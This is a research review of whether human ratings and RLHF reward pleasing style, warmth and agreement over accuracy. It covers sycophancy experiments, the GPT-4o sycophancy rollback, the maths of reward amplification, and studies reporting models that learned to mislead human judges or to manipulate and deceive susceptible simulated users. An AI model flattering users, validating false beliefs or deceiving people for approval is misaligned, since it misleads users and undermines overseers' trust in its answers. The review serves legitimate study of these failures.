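If training makes a model write more predictably, it might also teach the model to prefer predictable writing when it judges other models' answers. Nik Khah and Bahreini tested this with two open families of small models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr. They had each family's base model and the models from each later training stage write very short stories, then had each model judge 200 pairs of stories by the other family. They recorded the probability that the judge gave to each choice, averaged it over both orders of presentation, and estimated how it changed with the stories' predictability, holding length constant.

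Training made the models' own stories more predictable but barely changed the models as judges. To a base model from the other family, the trained OLMo-2 models' stories were 7 to 9% less surprising per token than those of the OLMo-2 base model, and the trained Zephyr models' stories were 24 to 25% less surprising. Most of this change came from supervised fine-tuning, as in Tülu 3. When the trained models judged which story was better, no model's preference for the more predictable story grew by as much as one percentage point, according to the best estimates. However, the study used only ten writing prompts and can't rule out an increase of about 5 points for the pairs that differed most.

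Training also made the judges more inclined to choose longer stories and to favour one display position when asked which story was more creative. Both base models could usually tell a real story from the same words in random order, but every trained model failed this test when asked which text was more creative. One version of Zephyr chose the scrambled text 87% of the time. The trained models all passed when asked which text was better, so the word "creative" seems to have caused the failures.

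This is reassuring about one risk, but only for small models of two families. Each pair also contained stories from two different stages of training, so the researchers could not fully separate a preference for predictable stories from a preference for the style of a particular stage. The result is also weak evidence about human preferences. *Cards Against LLMs* (2026) compared the choices of five models and human players over 9,894 rounds of a party game. The models agreed with one another about what was funny considerably more than they agreed with people.

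### Does the appeal of a style fade?

Someone who votes for the mugging joke may be hearing it for the first time, though regular users may have heard it many times. Raters can sincerely prefer the joke even if a chatbot that always tells it soon becomes dull. No study seems to have tracked people's reactions to a new model's distinctive style, such as the experimental Llama 4 Maverick's emojis, from its first appearance to see whether they tired of it.

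The closest evidence comes from a trial reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). The researchers adjusted the internal workings of a Llama model to make it more or less "relationship-seeking". The warmer versions joked, expressed emotion, talked about themselves and showed a friendly interest in the user. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one version each and had them talk to it every weekday for four weeks.

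In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. The warm versions had lost about as much appeal as the cold ones had gained, so people were also getting used to plainness. Helpfulness ratings hardly differed between the two and stayed stable. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the short-term preferences used in training overestimate how much people will like the warm style in the long run.

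The trial covered warmth and humour, so it can't show whether unusual wording or ideas lose their appeal in the same way. Familiarity alone can also change how people see a chatbot. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to a chatbot about relationships on five consecutive days. How competent, useful and close they found it depended more on repeated exposure than on whether it tailored its answers to them.

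*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* analysed 1.26 million Arena votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024, on pairs of models that had not changed. Overall, 17.1% of these votes were "both are bad", and for the same pair the share rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Individual voters became harsher over time. People who arrived later were harsher from their first recorded vote, probably because using better AI elsewhere had raised their standards.

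The choice between the two models was much more stable. In 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend. Stronger models are often newer, so if voters had been rewarding a novelty that wore off, this share should have fallen. It did fall in 2023, but few people were voting then and Arena offered only a small set of early models. The study did not measure style. Also, half of the votes were on pairs that Arena had shown for about two months or less, which may be too short for voters to tire of a model's manner.

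## Do these qualities win when they compete with accuracy?

People are more likely to miss factual errors when an answer's tone is assertive, and they give higher ratings to advice that takes their side, even when outsiders have judged them to be in the wrong. Both experiments had a standard of correctness separate from the ratings, which Arena's study of tone lacked. None of these experiments varied humour or novelty, so they don't show whether a joke or a surprise can also lead people to rate a worse answer higher.

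Raters may prefer a pleasing answer with an error to an accurate one, either because they notice the error and forgive it or because the answer's style keeps them from noticing. The vote looks the same in both cases, but only raters who know about the error are choosing appeal over accuracy.

### How much do factual errors cost an answer?

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Four language models wrote most of them, and the rest were the human-written originals. One group of crowdworkers marked whether each text contained any of ten kinds of error, including factual mistakes, repetition and refusals of reasonable requests. A different group scored the same texts from 1 to 5 for overall quality, using whatever criteria they thought important.

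The researchers then used a regression to estimate how many points each kind of error took off the quality score. Refusing the request lowered the score the most. Factual errors and inconsistency lowered it much less. Inconsistency means misreporting something in the request, such as a detail of the article to be summarised. Four kinds of error had no measurable effect, but these were the rarest, each occurring in less than 1% of the texts.

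People may care about facts even though factual errors lowered overall scores only a little. Anyone can recognise a refusal, but checking a claim takes work. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, the crowdworkers agreed with one another at 0.94 about refusals but only 0.64 about factual errors. If the first group marked errors that weren't there, or the second group overlooked real ones, the measured penalty for factual errors would be smaller than the penalty from someone who knew about them. Still, the result shows that an overall score is weak evidence of whether a text is true.

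Hosking and colleagues also included some texts that answered a different prompt. A summary of the wrong article deserves a low mark for relevance, but its facts are just as accurate, and crowdworkers were told to judge facts in absolute terms. They still marked more factual errors and self-contradictions in these texts. This looks like the halo effect in reverse, with a bad first impression making people find other faults.

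### Assertive answers and missed errors

In a second experiment, the researchers gave five models hidden instructions to write either assertively and persuasively or in a "cautious, defensive and uncertain way". Other instructions asked for either simple words, as if for a child, or technical language. Three groups of crowdworkers judged the resulting 1,500 texts. One group scored quality, another marked errors, and the third rated assertiveness and complexity.

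An instruction about tone might also change how many mistakes a model makes. To allow for this, the three researchers checked 300 texts themselves for each type of error. They concede that their judgments were not strictly unbiased, but used them to estimate the true error rate. They also left out refusals, because the cautious instruction had raised them from 3.5% to 24% of texts.

Crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more of them in assertive texts. They reported more factual errors in cautious texts than in texts written without instructions about tone, but the researchers found fewer in the cautious texts. The cautious texts tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong.

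The cautious texts also received the lowest quality scores. This comes close to showing that raters prefer a confident manner to accuracy, but a short, hesitant guide may be less useful than a longer one with a mistake in it. Across all the texts, assertiveness and quality scores correlated at 0.68. Hosking and colleagues point out that the causation could run in either direction, because people may also rate an answer as more assertive if they already consider it good.

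Assertiveness and emotional salience are different qualities, but they overlapped in this experiment. When asked how to make sloe gin, the assertive version of Llama 2 began "Ah, sloe gin! A classic, delicious, and versatile drink", while the assertive version of Command 52B just gave a recipe. Some of the missed errors may therefore have been due to enthusiasm rather than confidence, and the experiment can't separate the two.

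Technical language had a different effect. The researchers found fewer factual errors in complex texts than in simple ones, but crowdworkers reported about the same number in both and so did not credit the complex texts with being more accurate.

Programming questions offer another test because experts can check the answers. Hosking and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which people preferred ChatGPT's answers to human ones 39% of the time, although 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors. The study's researchers attributed this preference partly to ChatGPT's wordy, chatty style. But people preferred the human answers more often, and the two percentages don't show how many of the ChatGPT answers they preferred contained errors.

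### Why a separate accuracy score can mislead

Asking raters for a separate accuracy score, as HelpSteer does, helps little if tone sways that score too.

Suppose raters check 100 cautious answers and 100 assertive ones, and 40 of each contain a factual error. They notice 32 of the errors in the cautious answers but only 20 in the assertive ones, and they never mark a correct answer as wrong.

| | Cautious answers | Assertive answers |
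|---|---|---|
| Answers with an error | 40 | 40 |
| Errors that raters notice | 32 | 20 |
| Answers marked accurate | 68 | 80 |
| Answers marked accurate that contain an error | 8 (12%) | 20 (25%) |

According to these marks, the assertive answers are more accurate, although the two sets are equally good. A researcher who wanted to isolate the effect of tone might compare only answers that raters had marked accurate. In those comparisons, the assertive answer would be wrong about twice as often as the cautious one. If raters split their votes evenly, the researcher would conclude that tone made no difference, even though the assertive answers had won as many votes as a more accurate set.

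Adding the raters' accuracy scores to a regression causes the same problem. Sounding assertive raises those scores, so the regression attributes part of the benefit of assertiveness to accuracy. To avoid this, someone other than the raters has to establish which answers are correct, as Hosking and his co-authors did for their 300 texts.

### Agreement as an emotional reward

People enjoy hearing that they are right, so agreement and flattery can reward a user emotionally even when the wording is dry. They are also easier than humour to test against accuracy, because researchers can choose a false belief and see whether people prefer an answer that confirms it.

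A preference for answers that agree with the user is evidence of sycophancy only when the user is wrong. Suppose a user writes, "The red pigment was in the leaf all summer, wasn't it?" For most trees, an answer that agrees is wrong. If the user had written that many trees make their red pigment in autumn, agreeing would be correct, and a preference for that answer might just be a preference for the truth.

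In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that both people and reward models chose convincingly written sycophantic answers over correct ones "a non-negligible fraction of the time". They also reanalysed existing preference data and found that raters were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views.

This is direct evidence that agreement can beat accuracy, but it doesn't mean that the sycophantic answer usually won. The sycophantic answers were also well written, so some people may have chosen them for their persuasive arguments rather than for their agreement with the user.

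*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined the question again using votes from Arena, HH-RLHF and Community Alignment. Its automatic grader took into account whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but many pairs were tied on this measure, and the size of the difference varied between datasets. The largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. Much of the apparent preference for flattery in these datasets may therefore be a reasonable preference for answers that were right to agree.

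### Siding with a user who is in the wrong

The most thorough experiments on agreement are in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Science, 2026), where Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied advice about personal conflicts. The team includes all three researchers who created HumT, the measure of human-like language.

Two of the experiments used four dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. Reddit users had judged the writer to be in the wrong in all four. Participants, who didn't know the verdict, imagined being the writer and read one AI reply that either endorsed the writer's behaviour or agreed with the Reddit users. In the third experiment, participants spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that was either sycophantic or not.

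The table gives the estimated effect of a sycophantic reply on several ratings, all on scales from 1 to 7.

| Experiment | Participants | Quality of reply | Would return to it | "I was in the right" | Willing to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas, with tone varied | 804 | +0.64 | +0.83 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Dilemmas, with source varied | 801 | +0.90 | +0.96 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Participants' own conflicts | 800 | +0.46 | +0.61 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

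Participants rated the sycophantic replies about 9 to 15% higher in quality and trusted the sycophantic AI more. When they wrote to the other person in the conflict, 50% of those who had received sycophantic replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

The first experiment also separated agreement from warmth by giving each reply in two styles, one warm, informal and human-like, the other neutral and machine-like. The warm style had no statistically significant effect on quality ratings or on people's intention to return, so in this experiment people were rewarding what the reply said about them far more than its warmth. Style mattered only for moral trust, meaning belief in the AI's integrity. Sycophancy seems to have raised that trust less when the style was warm, though this result was only just significant.

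This result may not conflict with the success of enthusiastic answers on Arena, because the studies differ. Arena's voters can compare the tones of two answers, whereas each of these participants read only one reply. People may also like cheerfulness about a recipe more than friendliness about a quarrel. And the experiment was probably too small to detect an effect much smaller than a third of a point.

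These experiments treat the Reddit verdict as the correct answer. That is a reasonable standard for whether somebody behaved badly, but it isn't a fact like the origin of red pigment, and it may reflect the forum's own norms. The third experiment has no such standard, because nobody had judged who was in the wrong in the participants' own conflicts. Some participants who rated sycophantic answers higher may therefore have been in the right.

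Cheng and colleagues also had no neutral condition, because people often read neutral replies as approval. Without one, the difference in ratings could come from people liking endorsement, disliking disapproval, or both.

Participants often don't seem to have known that they were giving up good judgment for a pleasant reply. They frequently described the sycophantic AI as "objective", "fair" or "honest", and according to an article from Stanford (2026), they called the two kinds of AI objective at the same rate. The replies had also changed their minds about the conflict. A participant persuaded by the reply that the other person was at fault will then judge the reply by that belief and sincerely consider it good advice.

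The second experiment varied the supposed source of the reply. Participants rated identically worded replies 0.64 points higher in quality when they believed a person had written them. This effect was about 70% as large as that of sycophancy, which raised the quality rating by 0.90 points.

### Do people give a more accurate chatbot lower ratings?

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) measured how accurate several chatbots were and how much people liked them. The researchers made four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. The baseline had no special instructions. The "objective" version had instructions to put accuracy before agreement while remaining respectful. The mildly sycophantic version disagreed only very gently, and the strongly sycophantic one put agreement before the facts.

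All four versions had similar general knowledge, scoring between 53% and 54% on the MMLU-Pro test. The researchers tested how well they resisted pressure by asking questions from TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, and having a simulated user repeatedly argue for a different answer. They then randomly assigned each of 200 people to one version. Each person discussed three policies with it, such as a four-day working week, and rated it on five-point scales.

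| Version | Correct after pressure | Respect, compared with objective | Satisfaction, compared with objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | – | – |
| Baseline | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

People liked the most reliable version least, but ratings did not keep rising as accuracy fell. The strongly sycophantic version gave up almost all its correct answers under pressure, and people rated it no higher than the baseline. One reason may be that the baseline was already agreeable. On three tests, its answer matched the user's stated view 72 to 80% of the time. Similarly, *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that in conversations about choices, 62% of the considerations raised by an ordinary chatbot supported the option the person already favoured.

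The experiment doesn't show that anyone preferred a wrong answer, because the accuracy figures come from factual questions, while the ratings come from discussions of policies on which reasonable people differ. Naveed and Fain acknowledge that their instructions changed warmth and tone along with agreement, so raters may have scored the objective version lower because of its manner.

In a separate experiment, 198 other people wrote two emails and revised them with advice from one of the four versions. An AI grader rated the final emails about equally good across versions. The objective version's greater reliability did not measurably help, although writing emails may be too easy a task to reveal a difference.

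Hall and Hart reported a related experiment in *Computers in Human Behavior* in 2026. Lee (2026) describes the design in the Korean article *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* ("People are the ones who choose AI that agrees with them"). The 438 participants each discussed a relationship problem with one of three chatbots, which validated their thinking, challenged it, or behaved as a popular chatbot normally does. People enjoyed the validating chatbot more and were keener to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more and wrote longer, more developed replies. The ordinary chatbot had much the same effects as the validating one.

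Hall and Hart did not measure whether the advice was accurate or led to better decisions. Still, as in Peer and Babad's study of the Dr. Fox lecture, the ranking depends on what raters are asked. They would rank the validating chatbot first for enjoyment and the challenging one first for learning.

People may also choose an agreeable chatbot without thinking its advice is better. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, then picked the one they would most like to continue with. The sycophantic AI was picked by 54.6%, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance. People who chose it were especially likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging AI more often said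 it gave the most objective advice.

In other situations, people look for disagreement. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), participants chose between AI advisors that differed in whether they shared the participant's decision and the reasons for it. When asking for advice, people preferred an advisor that appealed to their values but recommended a different decision. They may have wanted to hear the best case for the alternative. Such an advisor may be more useful to someone who is still deciding than to someone who wants reassurance about a quarrel.

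### How to test humour and novelty

The experiments above varied assertiveness, complexity, agreement and warmth. To test humour, alarm or surprise in the same way, researchers would have to vary them separately from correctness. A study of agreement is a good starting point.

In *The supply and demand of AI sycophancy* (2026), Caprini, Goldberg and Jimenez Duran registered a plan to have 800 Americans answer multiple-choice questions. On 30 of the questions, each person sees an AI response that may be right or wrong and may agree or disagree with their own answer. The researchers select the response at random and use a set of standard explanations so that wording doesn't vary systematically with correctness or agreement. Participants estimate how likely the AI is to be correct, then rate its response out of five stars.

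Half of the participants learn the correct answer before they rate the response, and half learn it afterwards. This design distinguishes two reasons people might favour wrong answers that agree with them. If only participants who don't yet know the truth favour these answers, they are mistaking agreement for accuracy. If participants who know the truth favour them too, they value agreement for its own sake. Caprini and colleagues note that the ratings given before participants learn the truth correspond to how raters judge AI answers in practice.

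Researchers could test humour by replacing agreement with a joke. They would take questions with known answers and write a correct and an incorrect answer to each, then prepare a plain and a funny version of both. A fact-checker would confirm that the joke had not changed any claim, and all four versions would be the same length. Raters would then choose between a right answer and a wrong one. The results might look like this, with invented numbers:

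| Right answer | Wrong answer | Votes for the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Plain | 80% |
| Plain | Funny | 65% |
| Funny | Plain | 90% |
| Funny | Funny | 70% |

The first two rows show that a joke in the wrong answer can cut the accurate answer's share of votes from 80% to 65%, which is still a majority. In the Bradley-Terry formula, those shares correspond to leads of 1.39 and 0.62, so the joke adds 0.77 to the wrong answer's score.

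The last row tests whether jokes also make people less attentive to facts. If a joke only added 0.77 to an answer's score, jokes in both answers would cancel out and the right answer would get 80% again. It gets only 70%, so raters are worse at telling the right answer from the wrong one when both are funny. Lively delivery hid thin content in a similar way in the Dr. Fox lectures.

To find out why raters prefer the funny wrong answer, researchers could tell half of them which answer is correct before they vote. If the funny answer then loses its advantage, raters had been missing the error because of the joke. If it keeps some of its advantage, raters are knowingly giving up some accuracy for the joke.

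If each rater votes once, about 140 votes in each of the first two rows would usually be enough to detect a drop from 80% to 65%, but detecting a drop from 80% to 77% would take about 3,000 in each. So a small experiment that finds no drop would not rule out one large enough to change a close ranking.

Novelty of wording can be tested in the same way, by putting the same claims into common and uncommon phrases and checking with a base language model that one version really is less predictable. Novelty of ideas is harder, because changing an idea usually changes whether the answer is true. Researchers would need four kinds of claim:

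| | Expected | Surprising |
|---|---|---|
| True | The green pigment breaks down in autumn | Many trees make their red pigment in autumn |
| False | All the colours were in the leaf all summer | The red pigment rises from the roots |

A separate group would first rate how surprising each claim was. If raters reward surprise itself, surprising claims should gain votes whether they are true or false. If raters instead take familiarity as a sign of truth, as research on processing fluency suggests, the unsurprising false claim should get more votes than the surprising true one.

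The same experiment could use alarm instead, for instance by comparing a calm warning about a medicine with a frightening one. The researchers would have to decide how much alarm the facts justify, because a frightening tone can mislead even when every sentence is true.

The choice of errors would affect all of these results. A joke might easily outweigh a wrong date that few people would notice, but not an obvious error such as a recipe that calls for a cup of salt. Researchers should therefore include both minor and serious errors, and let some raters look things up. An experiment that used only obscure errors would make humour seem more powerful than it is, because raters who can't tell which answer is right have little else to judge by.

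## What happens when a model is trained on such ratings?

How much training exaggerates a slim majority preference among raters depends mainly on how strongly developers optimize the model for high rewards and on what else they reward.

### How a small bonus grows

Suppose the reward in the ideal solution to RLHF is the sum of q, the answer's quality, and t, a bonus for a lively tone. With β again as the strength of the penalty, the solution becomes

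p′(y) ∝ p(y) × exp(q(y) / β) × exp(t(y) / β)

Between a lively answer and a plain one of equal quality, the quality terms cancel, and training multiplies the odds of the lively answer by exp(t/β). A bonus of 0.3, which wins 57% of votes, has these effects:

| β | Odds of the lively answer multiplied by | Its share, if it began at 50% | If it began at 10% | If it began at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
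| 1 | 1.35 | 57% | 13% | 1.3% |
| 0.2 | 4.5 | 82% | 33% | 4% |
| 0.1 | 20 | 95% | 69% | 17% |
| 0.05 | 403 | 99.8% | 98% | 80% |

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) traces the amplification at small values of β to the penalty, which keeps the model close to its starting point and also keeps its answers varied. A developer who lowers β to give the reward more weight therefore also makes the answers less varied. Lowering β amplifies a preference for typical wording for the same mathematical reason.

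Training also amplifies differences in quality. In the autumn leaves example, the accurate, plain answer led by 0.5 on quality, but the lively, wrong answer gained 0.8 from its tone. At β = 0.1, a model that began by writing both equally often would end up writing the wrong answer 20 times as often as the right one. If the tone added only 0.3, the plain answer would keep a lead of 0.2, and the model would write it about 7 times as often as the lively one. Training would then have made the model more accurate, though less so than if raters had ignored liveliness, in which case the ratio would have been 148 to 1.

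Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive a more general formula. They apply it to answers that agree with a user's false belief, but it holds for any feature that an answer either has or lacks. For a lively tone, it gives

change in share = s(1 − s) × (M₁ − M₀) / Z

Here s is the share of lively answers before training, and M₁, M₀ and Z are the averages of exp(reward/β) among the lively answers, the plain answers and all answers. With s at 10%, a bonus of 0.3 and β at 0.1, the formula gives a rise of 59 percentage points, to 69%, which matches the table. The factor s(1 − s) is close to zero when a model almost never writes lively answers, which reflects the fact that training can only reward lively answers the model actually produces.

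The exponential gives great weight to the highest scores. Suppose every plain answer scores 0, while 95% of lively answers score −0.1 and the other 5% score 0.6. Lively answers then score slightly lower on average, and at β = 1 training makes them a little rarer. At β = 0.1, the few high-scoring answers dominate the average of the exponentials, and training multiplies the odds of a lively answer by about 20. Developers could therefore see no preference for lively answers in the average scores and still end up with a very lively model.

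A feature can also win most of its comparisons without earning a bonus. Lively answers might get 55% of the votes in nine comparisons out of ten but only 5% in the tenth, where the lively answer joked about a funeral. Bradley-Terry scores depend on the logarithm of the odds, which averages −0.11 across the ten comparisons, so the one large loss outweighs the nine narrow wins.

### Does the prediction hold?

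To test their theory, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added pressure from the user, who either suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first reply. For each prompt they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, and the correcting replies scored higher on the rest.

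The researchers then used best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. As N grew, the selected answers became more sycophantic on prompts where the reward was higher for agreement, and less sycophantic on the others. A model was also more sycophantic overall after RLHF than before, though this comparison involved only one pair of models.

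Best-of-N selection picks the highest-scoring of N answers, however small its lead. If lively answers always scored higher than plain ones, and a model wrote lively ones half the time, the one selected from four would be lively 94% of the time, whether the lead was 0.3 or 0.003.

Real training usually falls short of the ideal solution. The formulas assume that the reward model has learned the raters' preferences perfectly and that training finds the best balance between reward and penalty. The table above also assumes that a lively tone gets the same bonus on every prompt, although voters' tastes vary with the prompt.

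Other reward signals weaken the effect. If raters' votes supplied a fifth of the total reward and the other signals ignored tone, the bonus would shrink from 0.3 to 0.06, and at β = 0.1 it would multiply the odds by 1.8 instead of 20. Stopping training early also weakens it. If training ended when the logarithm of the odds had moved half as far as in the ideal solution, the original 0.3 bonus would multiply the odds by 4.5. A flawed reward model can strengthen the effect by exaggerating the raters' tastes.

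Sycophancy has risen in some published models and fallen in others. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) compares two 70-billion-parameter Llama models that Meta built from the same base model with different later training. Sycophantic agreement was about a tenth as common in the newer one, Llama 3.3, as in Llama 3.1. It was 3.6 times as common in Zephyr, which was made by fitting a Mistral model directly to preference data, as in the original Mistral model. These comparisons don't isolate which part of training was responsible, but they show that later training doesn't have to make a model more sycophantic.

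### Approval without correctness

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, reported that RLHF made models more convincing without making them more accurate. In their main task, a version of Llama 2 chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. One reward model was trained on Arena votes and another on people's judgments of similar arguments. They also trained a model to write programs and rewarded it for passing the two simplest tests of each program, because people who check code tend to rely on a few simple tests.

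The researchers then paid 35 people to judge the answers about stories, at three minutes per answer, and 10 students to judge the programs, at ten minutes per program. After the model was trained on the reward from Arena votes, people approved of its answers 9.4 percentage points more often, while correctness fell by 1.8 points, according to *The Policy Cliff* (2025). Approval rose by 6.0 points with the other reward model and by 14.3 points in programming, again with little or no gain in correctness. The share of wrong answers that people accepted also rose, by 18.3 points in programming and from 41% to 65% in the story task with the other reward model.

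*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a later re-examination by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, casts doubt on much of this. They found that the training code had cut the stories so short that 86 to 88% of the questions were impossible to answer from what remained. The reward model was never given the stories, so it could reward an argument for sounding plausible but could not check it. When they repeated the training with the original code, the model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

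They then switched to Llama 3.1, gave both models the full story and made some smaller changes. Training on the reward from Arena votes now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, the model barely did better than guessing. They repeated only one of the three set-ups and did not have people judge the results, so they haven't shown that the other findings were wrong. But the original experiment is now poor evidence about ordinary RLHF. It better illustrates what happens when a reward model lacks the information needed to judge whether an answer is true. Raters who vote on subjects they don't know and can't look up are in a similar position.

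Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback can encourage models to mislead people, and point out that this has already happened in a product. They attribute that case to feedback from users, which they distinguish from feedback from paid annotators.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The new version appealed to negative emotions as well as positive ones. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

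OpenAI trains such updates with several reward signals, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. This update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check". It also says that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

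Before the release, OpenAI's offline tests, which score a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users, the small group who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the users' reactions over the experts' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

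By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation reprinted in Khaleej Times, adds that the company called the winning version HH internally. Four employees said that users preferred HH's responses and were more likely to return to it daily. The accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. But The Decoder's summary of the investigation, *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, reports that the team responsible for the model's tone had found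 HH too sycophantic and advised against releasing it.

OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, including those involving personality and deception, as grounds for blocking a release even when A/B tests look good. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to experts' hands-on impressions, announce even subtle updates and let volunteers try some models early. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it had also promised to change training and system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy.

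The episode shows that users can respond well, in a short test, to a model that its developer withdraws within days. It is weaker evidence that the thumbs signal was to blame. Several changes shipped together, and OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment and did not report how the model would have behaved without that signal. Users may have pressed thumbs-up for warmth, agreement or a useful answer, and we can't tell which from OpenAI's account. The users who liked the model in the test may also not have been the ones who later complained.

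In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained models on feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users for good ratings. Even when only 2% of the users were susceptible, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving properly with everyone else. Averaging results across all users could easily hide this behavior.

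Immediate feedback also comes before people know how the advice will turn out. *RLHS* (2025) reports an experiment with shopping advice in which people were at first slightly more satisfied with a model trained on immediate feedback than with one trained to take simulated outcomes into account. Their satisfaction with the first model fell sharply once they learned the outcome.

### Does a warmer model make more mistakes?

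Training a model to be warm could make it less accurate, even if raters never choose a wrong answer because it is warm. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Nature, 2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher tested this on GPT-4o and four smaller models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families.

The researchers collected 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite each one in a warmer style while keeping its content. They then trained five models to imitate the rewritten replies. Human raters confirmed that the models sounded warmer afterward. The researchers tested each model before and after this training on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

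The original models had made errors on 4 to 35% of questions, depending on the task. Warmth training added 8.6 percentage points in medicine, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge. The gap between the warm and original models widened when the user sounded sad or stated a false belief:

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by warm models, in percentage points |
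|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| An expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

These figures come from several regressions, so the small differences between them mean little. Anger, happiness and closeness had no statistically significant effect on the gap. The paper's abstract gives a larger range of 10 to 30 points, but the average for ordinary questions was 7.4.

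The researchers checked several other explanations for the extra errors. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest Llama model scored 8.6 points lower on the knowledge test. The warm models also wrote shorter replies, but adjusting for length only reduced the extra errors from 7.4 points to 7.0.

The most important check tested whether any change of style would damage accuracy, by training three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style (direct, concise and emotionally neutral). The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower, and they consistently made fewer errors than the warm models. Instructing a model to be warm, without training it to be, also increased errors, though less and not as consistently.

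This experiment measures how much accuracy models lose when trained to be warm. It does not test preference training, because no rater chose between answers and the models learned by imitation. It also doesn't show that a friendly tone alone causes errors, because the researchers' definition of warmth included validating language as well as empathy and informality. A model that learns to validate users' feelings may also learn to validate their false beliefs, such as that the Earth is flat. The researchers asked GPT-4o to preserve the facts in its rewrites and checked a sample of 50, but a rewrite can keep every fact and still make a correction sound less firm. Training a model to be witty or enthusiastic without validating the user might have a different effect.

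Still, the result suggests how ratings could lead to errors that no rater preferred. Suppose raters choose the warmer of two accurate answers, and a developer trains a model on their votes. If warmth and agreement go together in the text models learn from, the model may become more likely to accept a user's mistake. Checking the rated answers for accuracy would not reveal the problem, because they were all correct.

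### How current models differ

Several projects now measure how models communicate separately from what they know. Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* describes one such test, AA-PersonalityBench, which has a judge score 30 personality traits, combines these scores into eight indexes, and measures 21 other characteristics of communication. The test doesn't measure accuracy, so it can show that one model is warmer than another but not that the warmer one makes more mistakes. Its prompts are private, which makes it harder for developers to train their models to do well on it, but also harder for outsiders to see why a model received its score.

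In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues compared ten models in 48,540 simulated conversations. A language model judged whether each model showed specific good or bad behaviours, and a majority of the human experts agreed with it in 83% of the cases they reviewed. Emotional support was a common strength. The models showed the desirable behaviours in 69% of evaluations but avoided the undesirable ones in only 53%.

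The best and worst models differed by 38.6 points on avoiding undesirable behaviour but by only 15.9 on desirable behaviour. Two models can therefore be about equally helpful but differ greatly in how well they avoid undesirable behaviour. However, these scores cover much more than flattery, and the rankings changed with the user's age and the weight given to each behaviour.

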